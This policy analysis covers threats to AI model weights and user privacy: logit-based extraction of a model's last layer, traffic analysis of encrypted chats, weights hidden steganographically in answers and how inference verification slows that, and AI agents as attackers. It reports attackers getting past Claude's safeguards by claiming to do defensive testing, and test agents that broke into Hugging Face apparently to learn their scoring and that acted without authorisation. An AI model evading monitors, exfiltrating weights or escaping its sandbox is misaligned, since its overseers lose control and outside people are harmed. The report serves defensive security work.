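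The last layer is a small part of a model. In LLaMA 65B it would hold about 262 million weights, or 0.4 per cent of the total, and nobody could run the model with only those weights. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences and no obvious way to extract the earlier layers.

### What providers changed, and what researchers found later

OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. By October 2025, OpenAI was the only major commercial provider that still showed customers token probabilities, and only for a few models, according to *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025).

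Hiding token probabilities doesn't stop the leak if customers can still adjust the score the model gives each token. Carlini and colleagues showed that an outsider could recover the differences between scores by seeing only which token the model chose. This took about 3.7 queries per score, compared with 0.25 when the API also returned probabilities.

In October 2026, Chen and Gong recovered the original scores, not just the differences between them (*Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*). In exact arithmetic this would be impossible, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the model's choices unchanged. But computers round large numbers more coarsely than small ones, so the same addition can change which token the model chooses. Given the likely range of the scores, 52 queries were enough to recover two of them exactly. The method worked on all 128 test inputs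 to a small Qwen model in each of three common serving programs.

These tests used openly available models and software, so they don't show that any commercial API is vulnerable. As a simple fix, Chen and Gong propose subtracting the largest score from all the scores before applying the customer's adjustments.

Khilar (2026), an independent researcher, argues in *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* that a cleverer method would not get these attacks past the last layer. Very different inner layers can produce identical outputs, so the outputs can't reveal which one the developer has. In one toy model, 1,792 of the 2,048 weights in an inner table could change without affecting any output.

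Khilar's result is less reassuring than it sounds, because a thief doesn't need the developer's exact weights, only a set that behaves the same way, and can ignore weights that don't affect the model's behavior. Finding such a set for a large model may still be far too hard, but the result doesn't prove that, and it covers only toy models.

### How well RAND's measures fit extraction

RAND's 2024 report covers extraction through an API but leaves out a model's architecture, which includes its width. The same set of queries can therefore reveal the model's width along with information that the levels do cover.

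RAND's low feasibility scores for extraction were tentative. Most of its experts agreed that the feasibility of AI-specific attacks was very uncertain, and the report called for more research.

The suggested measures work better against an attacker who wants the whole model than against one who wants a single layer. The SL3 cap on queries is based on the assumption that copying a whole model takes months, but copying babbage's last layer took fewer than 40 million queries. If each query returned one token, copying the layer would take less than five days at 100 tokens a second.

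Adding noise to the model's token probabilities, an SL4 suggestion, also has mixed results. In Khilar's toy model, more noise made the copied weights less accurate, but the model's width was still recoverable when the noise was about as large as the scores.

### Guessing the topic of an encrypted conversation

Chatbots usually send an answer in small pieces, often one token at a time, so that the user can start reading immediately. Encryption hides the words but not their length, because each encrypted piece is as long as the original plus a fixed amount. An internet provider, a government or somebody on the same café Wi-Fi can record the sizes of the pieces and the time between them.

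*Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) reports that in 2024 Weiss and colleagues used the sizes of encrypted packets to reconstruct 27 per cent of AI assistants' responses and infer the topic of 53 per cent. In *Whisper Leak* (2025), McDonald and Bar Or of Microsoft tested whether an observer could pick out conversations on one sensitive topic, including when the provider sends several tokens together.

The researchers used an AI model to write 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal. They sent each version 100 times to each of 28 models, along with up to 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They then trained software to recognise the money laundering conversations from the sizes and timings alone, and tested it on versions of the question left out of its training.

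For 17 of the 28 models, the best software scored above 97 per cent on a measure that rewards catching the right conversations and penalises false alarms. Random guessing would score about 46 per cent. The software scored lower on Google's Gemini models, at 82 to 84 per cent, and on Amazon's Nova models, at 71 to 78 per cent.

McDonald and Bar Or also considered a case with 10,000 ordinary conversations for every one about money laundering. For the same number of models, 17, they projected that an observer could catch a fifth of the target conversations with no false alarms.

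The experiment was too small to establish this. Even if the software had raised no false alarms on the 11,716 unrelated questions, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as one in 3,900, at 95 per cent confidence. At that rate, only about 7 per cent of the conversations it flagged would be about money laundering. The projections also depend heavily on how many of the money-laundering conversations the observer tries to catch. For four of the 17 models, trying to catch half instead of a fifth reduces the share of flagged conversations that are genuine from 100 to 10.5 per cent.

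McDonald and Bar Or themselves advise a conservative reading. They also point out that a real observer could get better results by collecting more training data, which helped in their tests, or by watching the same person over many conversations. A government looking for people to investigate further might accept many false alarms.

### How providers responded to the traffic leak

McDonald and Bar Or began warning providers in June 2025 and published their results that November. OpenAI and xAI introduced fixes in August, Mistral in September, and Microsoft in October for the models it hosts on Azure. Some other providers declined to act, and several never replied. All the measurements date from before the fixes, so they don't describe how those services behave now.

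OpenAI and Microsoft add filler of random length to each piece of an answer. In a test on GPT-4o mini, this reduced the observer's score from 97.5 to 92.9 per cent. Sending five tokens at a time or mixing in fake packets had a similar effect, although fake packets typically double or triple the traffic. McDonald and Bar Or chose GPT-4o mini for their summary because it was hard to protect. Sending tokens in groups worked much better for most of the other models they tested. They judged that the random filler probably makes the attack impractical for now.

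Later work also examines AI agents. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) collected encrypted traffic from ordinary chats and from groups of agents working together. Its software identified which model had produced the traffic with 97.7 per cent accuracy, according to *Detecting Shadow AI*, and could recognise a task from the traffic of a single agent. But an observer needs software trained for each provider and access to the network path, and still gets only a probable answer.

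None of this helps anyone obtain the weights, so it falls outside RAND's scope. A developer could reach SL5 and still let a network operator guess which customers are asking about money laundering. SL5 includes constant response times, which would remove the timing information, but the sizes usually reveal much more. For Mistral's large model, the best score was 100 per cent using sizes alone and 64 per cent using timings alone.

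This kind of privacy would fit awkwardly into the existing levels. Developers generally choose a security level according to how dangerous a model would be in the wrong hands, but the harm from leaked conversations depends on what people discuss. A small, harmless model that answers medical questions may need more protection against such leaks than a much more capable one that writes software.

### Hiding weights in ordinary answers

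In the third form of leakage, an attacker already controls a server that runs the model. Even if the developer blocks every outside connection except the one that carries answers to customers, the attacker can choose between plausible words in those answers so that the choices encode pieces of the model's weights. An accomplice posing as a customer collects the answers and decodes them. Security researchers use the term steganography for hiding a message inside an innocent one.

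The SL4 cap on outgoing data is hard to apply to a busy service. In RAND's example, the cap for a one-terabyte model is 50 gigabytes a year. A service that sends out 1,000 gigabytes a day would need 7,300 groups of servers, each with its own cap. An attacker who controlled 20 of the groups could take a full copy of the model in a year without exceeding any of the caps.

Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, propose checking the model's answers. A trusted system logs every prompt and answer, along with the seed, a number that determines the model's random choices as it writes. A separate verification server takes a random sample of the answers and works out which tokens an honest server would have produced. If an answer's tokens differ too much from these, the verification server raises an alarm.

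The check works because inference is almost reproducible when no one tampers with it. The software picks each token according to the model's probabilities, using pseudorandom numbers determined by a seed. A second computer with the same weights, prompt and seed should therefore pick the same token.

Repeating a model's computation doesn't always produce the same token, because of rounding. The result of adding several numbers can depend slightly on their order, and a server may change the order according to how many requests it is handling at once. The difference is usually far too small to matter, but occasionally two tokens score so closely that it changes which one the model picks. In Rinberg and colleagues' experiments, the token changed at only about 2 per cent of positions.

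An attacker who wants to avoid detection can hide data only where an honest server might have chosen a different token. A free choice among 100,000 tokens carries about 16.6 bits, while a choice between two carries one bit. If the attacker gets a two-way choice at 2 per cent of positions, he can hide an average of 0.02 bits per token, or about 0.1 per cent of what a free choice would allow.

Checking an answer also takes less computing time than writing it, because the verification server already has the whole answer and can process every position at once instead of producing one token after another. The server doesn't need to check every answer. If 1 per cent of answers contain hidden data, a random sample of 460 has a 99 per cent chance of including at least one of them.

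### How much the check slows a leak

Rinberg and colleagues tested the method on four openly available models, using 500 real user prompts and answers of up to 500 tokens. They calculated the most information anyone could hide without producing tokens that the check would reject, rather than simulating a particular attacker. For the largest model, Qwen3-30B, this was less than 0.5 per cent of the normal capacity, which would slow a leak at least 200 times. Stealing a one-terabyte model through 1,000 gigabytes of daily traffic would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

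Whether 200 days is long enough depends on how quickly the model loses its value. A rival might have little use for a model that old, but a model that can help build weapons could still be dangerous. A thief who settled for a compressed copy half the size would need only about 100 days.

The rate of false alarms is unclear. The paper's abstract gives it as below 1 per cent, but the list of contributions gives 0.01 per cent. If the rate applies to each token, a rate of 0.01 per cent would trigger an alarm on about 5 per cent of honest 500-token answers, and a rate of 1 per cent would do so on more than 99 per cent. A security team would therefore have to look for patterns across many answers, and Rinberg and colleagues leave each developer to decide how.

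Rinberg and colleagues present the method mainly as a way to move from SL3 to SL4 and as a basis for SL5. The move to SL4 is plausible, since the method slows a theft that could be over in a day enough to give the developer months to discover the intruder. The claim about SL5 is more tentative. The method works only if the verification server, the logs and the random selection of answers are all secure, and an OC5 operation would have the time and money to attack those too. Rinberg and colleagues suggest isolating the verification server almost completely, which is easier than isolating a server that has to handle customer requests.

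The paper is inconsistent about whether an attacker can choose the seeds. Its threat model lets an outside attacker choose them, but an appendix says the attacker must have no influence over them, because someone who can choose the random numbers can use them to send a message. OpenAI's API has accepted seeds from customers, and a developer that offers this feature might have to withdraw or restrict it to get the full protection.

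The method also assumes that the attacker can't send data through timing. McDonald and Bar Or studied timing as an accidental leak of users' data, but an intruder who controls the server could vary it on purpose. Even one bit hidden in the timing of each token would be far more than an intruder could hide in the text under verification. An intruder could also hide data in the random filler that protects users' privacy. A developer that uses both verification and filler should add the filler on a trusted machine, after the answer has left the server that holds the weights.

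One of the paper's authors works at Anthropic. The acknowledgements thank Jacob Lagerros for insights from implementing the scheme in real-world settings, but don't name a company that uses it.

### Omissions and measures that have aged

Critics object that RAND's levels neglect inference-time leakage, partly because they don't cover what encrypted traffic reveals about customers. That limit was reasonable for a report on theft, but the levels don't measure whether customers' conversations are safe, so a company can't support that claim by citing its security level.

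The goals of the levels do cover extraction and weights hidden in answers, but the benchmarks date from May 2024, two months after the experiment on OpenAI's models and 18 months before the proposal to verify inference. A developer could therefore report that it had implemented every measure on the SL4 list without verifying inference, even though the goal of stopping OC4 attackers gives it good reason to consider verification now.

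## AI agents as attackers and RAND's five attacker classes

In 2024, RAND ranked attackers largely by how many skilled people they had, how long those people could work and how much they could spend. This made sense when sophisticated hacking required human experts, who are scarce and expensive. AI agents, models that use software tools to carry out long tasks with little supervision, can now do some of the experts' work. A small group with good agents might attempt an attack that once required a large team.

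### What cheaper skilled labour would buy

To steal a model's weights, an intruder typically has to map the developer's network, find flaws in its software, write code that exploits them, steal passwords and move from one machine to the next. A criminal gang can divide these jobs among specialists. If an AI agent can do most of them, one person can run several copies at once and pay for computing time instead of wages.

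As an illustration, suppose an OC2 attacker, a lone professional, spends the class's whole $10,000 budget on skilled labour. If that labour becomes ten times cheaper, the same money buys what used to cost $100,000. After a second tenfold fall in price, it buys what used to cost $1 million, the budget limit for OC3, so the lone professional could afford as much skilled work as a crime syndicate could in 2024.

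But labour is only part of the difference between the classes. Suppose a $1 million operation spent $800,000 on labour and the rest on servers, stolen passwords and bribes. If the labour cost fell by 99% and the other costs stayed the same, the operation would still cost $208,000, more than 20 times the OC2 budget. RAND also assumes an OC3 gang has major attack infrastructure before it starts.

AI may make some of that infrastructure cheaper. *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents* (2026) suggests that advanced hacking agents could set up their own proxy networks, which hide where an attack comes from. AI seems much less likely to provide the legal cover and intercepted communications that a state gives an OC4 operation. It also can't make an outsider a trusted employee, although a convincing AI-written message might persuade a real employee to hand over a password.

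Cheaper labour from AI agents undermines RAND's definitions less than the budgets suggest. An operation belongs in OC3 if it is roughly comparable to ten experienced professionals working for several months, so one person whose agents matched that team would belong there too. An essay in the national security journal Just Security similarly defines highly autonomous cyber-capable agents as systems that can run operations that now take tens of experienced hackers, several months and at least $1 million. Those requirements are slightly above RAND's limits for OC3.

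The classes can therefore still describe how strong an attack is, but they are a worse guide to who could launch it and how often. More frequent attacks would raise the chance that one succeeds, even if none was stronger than before.

### How well AI agents can hack

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures the length of hacking tasks that AI models can complete on their own. It estimates how long each task would take a human expert, then works out the task length at which a model succeeds 80 per cent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, that length was 16 minutes.

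According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, the length of cyber tasks that AI models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, a nearly sixfold increase each year. AISI's previous estimate, in November 2025, was a doubling every eight months, or nearly threefold a year. Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. Mythos completed all six of the longest tasks, which would take an expert between eight and 12 hours, on every attempt.

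AISI doesn't know whether these two models mark the start of a faster trend. It lacks longer tasks to test them on. It timed human experts on only a little over a third of the tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. It also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over time, which makes the newest models look weaker than they are.

AISI's cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an agent must complete a long chain of steps, are closer to a real attack. One range, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and would take human experts about 20 hours, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. In AISI's May results, a newer version of Mythos completed it in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three. Mythos also completed "Cooling Tower", a simulated industrial control system, in three of ten attempts.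 No model had completed it when AISI first tested GPT-5.5, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

The agents don't necessarily save much money yet. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, a full attempt would cost $1,000, so with six successes in ten, each completed attack would cost about $1,670. An expert charging an assumed $100 an hour would cost $2,000 for 20 hours of work. The greater advantage may be that an attacker can start another copy of an agent at any time, whereas experts are hard to recruit. Sulmeyer's *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* (2026) lists the difficulty of assembling enough experts as one reason cyberattacks have rarely had broad, lasting effects on a country.

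An OC3 operation also involves far more than twenty hours of work. Ten professionals working full time for three months would put in about 4,800 hours, 240 times as much. The range results show that an agent can complete a task that would take an expert about twenty hours, but not that it can replace a crime syndicate.

### What a simulated network can't show

An agent on one of AISI's ranges starts with access to the network, so the test leaves out the initial break-in. The ranges also have no security staff responding to the attack, and AISI does not penalise agents for setting off alerts. An agent can therefore try one noisy method after another, whereas a single alert at a well-run company might end the attack.

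The designers of a range also build in a series of flaws that leads to the goal. A real network may have no such route, or the only route may involve bribing someone. The results are still informative, because many real companies have weak defences, but they don't show whether Mythos could get past a developer's SL3 measures, let alone copy terabytes of weights unnoticed.

The ranges also don't measure how much AI helps a person with little hacking experience. AISI commissioned a separate trial to measure this, which RAND published as *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (2026). The trial found no statistically significant benefit from AI. Participants generally struggled even with AI help, and almost none succeeded at the harder challenges.

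RAND's researchers reached a very different conclusion about newer models. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) compared AI agents with humans and found that the AI of April 2026 made hacking abilities much more widely available than the language models of 2025 had. The findings are compatible because a novice may not know how to use a chatbot's advice, but this matters less if an agent can carry out the attack itself.

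Developers can try to keep hackers from using their most capable models, but they can't withdraw a model whose weights anyone can download. In 2025, AISI found that these open models were six to ten months behind the best closed models at hacking, and by July 2026 it had found a smaller gap. AISI cautions that these findings don't predict whether open models will match the more recent advances of Mythos and GPT-5.5. If they do, the number of people who can mount a given attack could grow quickly.

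### The espionage campaign of 2025

The best-known real attack by AI agents came from hackers who already had state backing. Anthropic detected suspicious activity in September 2025 and later attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. It disclosed the attack that November in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025).

The hackers tried to get into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. They got around Claude's safeguards by persuading it that it was doing defensive testing for a cybersecurity firm. *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*, the law firm Paul, Weiss' summary of the report, states that Claude carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the operation independently.

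If Anthropic's figure means that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the labour, the same staff could have run five to ten times as many operations. But the remaining tasks, such as choosing targets and deciding what to steal, could have been the most difficult and might have taken up most of the hackers' time.

The campaign suggests that a state can use AI to attack more targets. It is weaker evidence that AI lets a small group attack like a state, because the group behind the campaign may have had infrastructure and intelligence that no AI model provided. An extortion case that Anthropic described earlier in 2025 is closer to the concern about small groups. An attacker had Claude scan thousands of entry points to company networks, break in, steal data and write ransom notes demanding up to $500,000. That looks like the work of a gang, but the victims may have been easier to break into than a leading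 AI developer.

### Which of RAND's scores AI could change

RAND's feasibility scores help show where easier access to skill would matter most. The table gives a selection from Nevo and colleagues, and its last column shows whether they warned that the nature of the attack could change very rapidly. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker has not yet found or fixed.

| Attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 | Warning of rapid change |
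|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting flaws that already have a fix | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | No |
| Finding and exploiting individual zero-days | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 | No |
| Direct access to zero-days at scale | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | No |
| Social engineering, such as tricking staff | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | Yes |
| Eavesdropping and wiretaps | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | No |
| Planting a job candidate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | No |

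RAND attached that warning to seven of the 38 vectors, but not to either kind of zero-day attack. That omission now looks like a mistake. By May 2026, as AISI noted, defenders were reporting significant advances in using recent models to find software flaws, and attackers can use the same ability.

Defences against a large supply of zero-days now begin at SL3, the lowest level whose attackers score above 1. If AI raised the OC2 score from 1 to 2, these defences would have to begin at SL2. RAND also asks for four independent layers of security at SL4, partly because OC4 attackers have so many zero-days. If a criminal gang had a similar supply, that would be a good reason to ask for more than two layers at SL3.

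That gang would still have no good way to tap communications or plant an employee. It would resemble OC4 in one respect and OC3 in others, so it fits poorly on a scale where each class has all the abilities of the classes below it. The classes work best when an attacker's abilities increase together, and AI is likely to increase some much faster than others.

RAND advises readers to choose the class that fits best and adjust their defences where the expected attacker differs from it. A developer could follow this advice by preparing for OC4 attacks on its software while keeping its other defences at SL3. That would be more work than citing a single level, but the developer would avoid paying for extra physical defences, such as soundproof walls, when attackers had only become better at finding software bugs.

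Anthropic instead ranks attackers who use AI with a scoring system that gives up to 35 points for the threat an actor poses, including intent and technical skill, and up to 35 for the harm the model could enable. Claude judges an actor's skill from the prompts and tools they use. This works better than counting people for assessing a small but well-equipped group. But it relies on records of how someone used the model, so it would be little help against an attacker running a downloaded model on their own computers.

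### What RAND wrote about changing threats

The main chapters of RAND's 2024 report mention the misuse of AI for cyberattacks as a general danger of advanced models, and so as a reason to protect the weights, but they don't discuss thieves using one model to steal another. RAND's 2026 report on algorithmic insights reprints the five attacker classes unchanged. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues sorted their workshop notes into categories that included agent-based attacks and theft by a misaligned AI, meaning one that acts against its developer's intentions, but neither became one of the report's 44 attack vectors.

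RAND said that its scores estimated "current feasibility" and that some could change substantially. It said the scores might underestimate the threat, partly because new tools make existing attacks easier. It also cautioned against judging an attack by its price. A state that already has the people and tools pays much less for each additional attack than the $500,000 an analyst might estimate for finding or buying a flaw in the Chrome browser.

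This is a good answer to anyone who faults RAND for not predicting the models of 2026, but it doesn't help a company that still relies on the 2024 scores. Whether company frameworks can absorb such changes depends on how they refer to the levels. RAND could update the scores without redefining the classes by asking experts to rate each attack again as if every attacker had the best AI available to them.

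### How AI helps defenders

Defenders can also use AI, so more capable attackers won't necessarily succeed more often. In a two-week test, AISI staff used several advanced models to search a copy of their research platform for errors in its cloud settings, and they found and fixed several real problems. RAND gives attacks that exploit such errors a score of 2 even for amateurs, so fixing them first removes an easy way in.

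AI developers have a particular advantage, because they can use their newest models on their own systems before anyone outside gets access. They can also see the source code and network plans that an attacker has to work out. However, fixing a flaw can take longer than finding it, because a company has to check that the fix doesn't break anything, while an attacker can tolerate failed attempts. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists this need for reliability among the disadvantages of defence.

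The same paper counts the time an attack takes as an advantage for defenders, but agents could shorten attacks. If an agent finishes in one day, staff who would have noticed an intruder on the third day are too late. Automated monitoring could respond faster, but only if the company trusts it to shut systems down without human approval. *The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, predicts that attackers may have the advantage until defensive AI is widely used. It describes hospitals and schools as the greatest concern because they have far less money for security than a leading AI developer.

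### When the developer's own model attacks

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking ability in a supposedly isolated environment. METR, a nonprofit that investigated the incident, reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the test was scored.

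AISI discovered an incident of its own on 28 July, when its security staff noticed unusual data transfers during a routine test. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents had taken sustained action against real people and organisations without authorisation. AISI had given the agents access to the open internet and disabled some of their safety filters to see what they could do.

RAND's five attacker classes don't describe AI agents well. Seven hundred agents are not equivalent to 700 hackers, since copies of one model may all make the same mistake. The agents also have no budget of their own, because the developer pays for the computers they run on.

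The closest match for an AI agent is the insider in OC3, but RAND assumes that an insider has much less expertise than the professional gangs in the same class. An agent working inside a developer's network could have both the insider's access and the gang's expertise. Unlike a human insider, it could also run as multiple copies at once.

Some of RAND's measures would still help against AI agents. Strict permissions, which begin at SL1, limit what an agent can reach, and SL4's limits on outgoing data would make it harder for an agent to copy its own weights elsewhere. SL3's rule that two people must approve changes to sensitive code would also work, as long as another copy of the agent can't give the second approval. But background checks and measures against bribery apply only to people.

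In October 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, National Security Agency and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published voluntary guidance that calls these cases "SI control incidents", where SI stands for super intelligence. According to the National Law Review, the term covers significant actions that an agent takes without being instructed to and that break the limits its operator set. The AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas in an ordinary cybersecurity incident a computer system is the target.

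The guidance treats an agent as instructed if an attacker told it what to do, even through hidden text in a document it was reading. The 2025 espionage campaign would not count as a control incident, because the hackers directed Claude, but the attack on Hugging Face probably would. This distinction helps investigators decide what to fix, but security staff may not be able to tell the two cases apart during an attack, so they need controls that work in both.

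The agencies tell developers to expect that agents will often find and exploit weaknesses in whatever confines them. They single out the dangers that an agent will copy model weights or run a model without monitoring. They also advise developers to test the monitoring software, because an agent's output may contain an attack on it. After an incident, they recommend pausing similar agents and checking that the improved controls would have caught what happened, for example by replaying the agent's actions.

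The guidance sets out ten practices instead of levels, so outsiders can't tell from a developer's compliance how capable an agent the developer can contain. A scale that showed this would need to describe what the agent has managed to do in tests, what it can access and how many copies are running. AISI's ranges could help measure what an agent can do if they included active defenders. A draft standard for SL5 has begun to address misaligned models, but RAND's five attacker classes still don't include them.

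## Google DeepMind's framework and the cost of a fixed reference

AI companies that cite RAND's levels in their safety policies rely on a scale that predates most of these changes in hacking. Critics worry that this makes the companies slower to adapt. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, is a good test case because it has published four versions of its Frontier Safety Framework since May 2024 and referred to RAND in all of them. The framework sets capability thresholds, such as the ability to give serious help with a cyberattack, and explains how Google plans to protect a model that reaches one.

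### The argument against citing a 2024 scale

The argument has three premises:

- Attacks on AI developers change faster than a published scale does.
- A scale that many companies cite is costly to revise, because each company then has to reconsider its own policy.
- Once a company has named a level as its target, its staff concentrate on what that level measures.

If all three are true, a company that cites RAND will be slow to protect anything the 2024 report left out and to respond to attackers RAND didn't foresee.

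Nobody seems to have made this argument in full in print, but each premise has some support. RAND expected its benchmarks to need correction, and AISI's measurements of AI's growing hacking ability suggest that they may need it soon. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with policies of this kind. Even if only some cite RAND, several companies would have to make separate decisions if the levels changed. On the third premise, RAND warned that an overly prescriptive framework can distract an organisation from its particular needs, and noted that general frameworks such as NIST's had moved away from predefined levels.

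A related objection is that formal levels equate security with enforcing policy. Even if a company ensures that nobody keeps model weights on a laptop, a skilled intruder might still reach the server. This objection applies more strongly to RAND's lists of measures than to its goals, so it matters which of the two a company cites.

### How Google's use of the levels changed

Google DeepMind (2024) published version 1.0 of its framework on 17 May 2024, 13 days before RAND announced its finished scale, so it presumably used an earlier draft of the scale. The framework had five security levels of its own, numbered 0 to 4, and gave rough RAND equivalents for the top four. Level 1, which included better access lists and locked-down storage for models, was "approximately RAND L3.5". Level 2 stopped most people outside the core research team from reaching the weights on their own, yet Google put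 it at L3 to L4, a range that starts below Level 1's equivalent. Google had not yet decided which capabilities required which level.

In version 2.0 of its framework, Google DeepMind (2025) dropped its own security levels and recommended a RAND level for each capability threshold. The table shows how those recommendations changed. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

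| What the model can do | Version 2.0, February 2025 | Version 3.0, September 2025 | Version 3.1, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give serious help with a CBRN attack | 2 | 2 | 2+ |
| Make attacks on poorly defended organisations much cheaper | 2 | No separate threshold | No separate threshold |
| Give serious help with high-impact cyberattacks | 2 | 2 | 2+ |
| Manipulate people's beliefs and behaviour, with severe harm | No threshold | 2 | 2+ |
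| Substantially speed up AI development | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Fully automate AI research | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), version 3.0, defines "security level N" in a footnote as controls "generally aligned with RAND SL N". Since version 2.0, Google has specified that this refers to RAND's principles and not its benchmarks, and the footnote includes RAND's own statement that the benchmarks are not a complete standard. Google can therefore aim for level 3 without following RAND's SL3 benchmarks. In another footnote, Google concedes that RAND did not design its scale for models that accelerate AI research, but calls it the most useful reference available.

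The main security change in version 3.1, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), is the new level 2+. It starts from RAND's SL2 and adds measures against insiders and well-resourced attackers who don't work for a state. Examples include:

- a dedicated insider risk team
- background checks on staff with sensitive access
- tests in which hired hackers imitate a well-resourced group
- a team that can respond to incidents at any hour

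This partly fills a gap in RAND's scale, which doesn't account for insiders until SL3. But SL3 is meant to stop both insiders and criminal syndicates, and Google doesn't explain how much of that protection level 2+ provides. According to the footnotes, level 3 may add measures that prevent any one person from reaching the weights alone, so a company at level 2+ might have a good insider risk team and still let a trusted engineer copy the weights without a colleague's approval.

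Google may soon have to apply this level in practice. According to the blogger thezvi's review of the safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google reported in October 2026 that it could not rule out that its new model, Gemini 4 Argon, was approaching the cyber threshold and the biological part of the CBRN threshold without safeguards. The safety report, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, which suggests that the model had not reached the threshold for level 3.

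Level 2+ seems low for a model that is very good at hacking. Google DeepMind acknowledges that well-resourced states might want to steal such a model, and SL4 is the lowest level on RAND's scale meant to stop most ordinary state operations. Google stops at 2+ because it believes automated defences and social adaptation could limit the damage from a theft, while higher security would slow innovation. That is a judgement about trade-offs, and citing a different scale would not have changed it.

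### Secrets, distillation and internal use

The security levels in all four versions of the framework protect model weights. Version 3.1 also covers unauthorised changes to the weights, and level 2+ may include checking training data for signs of tampering. RAND had left both out of scope. Google could therefore extend its goals beyond RAND's without waiting for RAND to revise anything.

No version of the framework recommends a level of protection for algorithmic secrets or distillation. This doesn't show that Google neglects them, because the framework covers only severe risks and Google has other security policies, such as its Secure AI Framework, which it applies to data, infrastructure and applications as well as models. Google's threat intelligence team also detected the campaign to extract Gemini's reasoning, so naming a RAND level in one policy did not stop other parts of the company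 from working on distillation, which the level doesn't measure.

Google DeepMind's own reasoning makes the omission of secrets harder to defend. In version 3.0, and again in 3.1, it explains that it recommends only level 3 for a model that speeds up AI development because it expects the speed-up to come from "systems of models integrated with workflows, rather than the model alone". It concludes that stolen weights would matter less, which counts against very strict security for them.

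But if much of the value is in the workflows, a thief has a reason to steal those too. Suppose a company's researchers have worked out how to divide a research project among 1,000 copies of a model, check the results and feed them back into training. A rival with a slightly weaker model might gain more from a description of that system than from the weights. Google's reasoning justifies less protection for the weights, but its framework sets no level for the system around them. This is the best evidence in the four versions that a scale for weights can leave a company with the wrong options, because Google recognised that the value might lie elsewhere but its levels only let it adjust the security of the weights.

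Google's treatment of internal use has changed more. Version 1.0 listed automated monitoring of large internal deployments as one possible safeguard. The review process in version 2.0 applied to models that Google was about to make generally available. Version 3.0 also required a review before large-scale internal use of a model that had reached one of the thresholds for AI research, and version 3.1 replaced "large scale" with "high-risk". The last change is sensible because a single team using a model to build the company's security systems could do more damage than thousands of employees using it to summarise meetings.

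For models that reach only the CBRN, cyber or manipulation thresholds, Google requires no such review of internal use. Google DeepMind judges that baseline controls, such as background checks and access restrictions, are enough to deal with insider misuse. It may be right about its own employees. But an intruder with an employee's login would also get a powerful hacking model without the safeguards Google requires for customers, and RAND's scale would not have prevented this either.

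The timing of tests may leave another gap. Google's security recommendations apply to further development as well as release, so an unreleased model's weights need protection once Google finds that the model has reached a threshold. But the framework requires a full capability assessment only before a new model's first external deployment, so it sets no deadline for assessing a model that Google never intends to release. Google does make lighter checks after each round of later training, and it can use evidence from its own research to judge whether a model is speeding up AI development.

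### Whether citing RAND slowed Google down

Google appears to be revising its framework without waiting for an outside body to act. It has done so three times in 23 months, at intervals of seven to nine months, and each time it changed its thresholds, its levels or both. When RAND's SL2 no longer seemed enough, Google created an intermediate level.

The revisions were still slow compared with the growth in AI's hacking ability. From February 2025 until April 2026, a little over 14 months, Google recommended level 2 for models that help with cyberattacks. On AISI's trend, the length of hacking tasks that AI could complete would have grown about eightfold in that time. But Google could easily have switched to RAND's SL3 at any point. It said it stayed at level 2 because of the harm to innovation, so RAND's scale probably didn't cause the delay.

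Version 1.0 of the framework gives a rough idea of what Google would have done without RAND's labels. Google used its own levels and measures then, and they also protected only weights. Google explained that anyone who has the weights may be able to remove a model's safeguards. The comparison is imperfect because Google was already consulting RAND's work. Still, it suggests that Google focused on weights because of the harm it was worried about, and would probably have left out secrets even without RAND's labels.

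Anthropic and OpenAI also have policies of this kind. A company can revise its own security level more quickly than a shared one, whether to respond to new attacks or to lower its requirements, as Anthropic did when it narrowed ASL-3 at the last minute in 2025. If Anthropic had promised RAND's SL3, it could still have changed its promise, but outsiders could have seen more easily that the new one was weaker.

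Google's framework supports the worry about a fixed scale in one respect. The footnote that defines its levels cites two specific pages of RAND's 2024 report, so if RAND revised the levels, Google's definition would still refer to the old ones until Google changed it.

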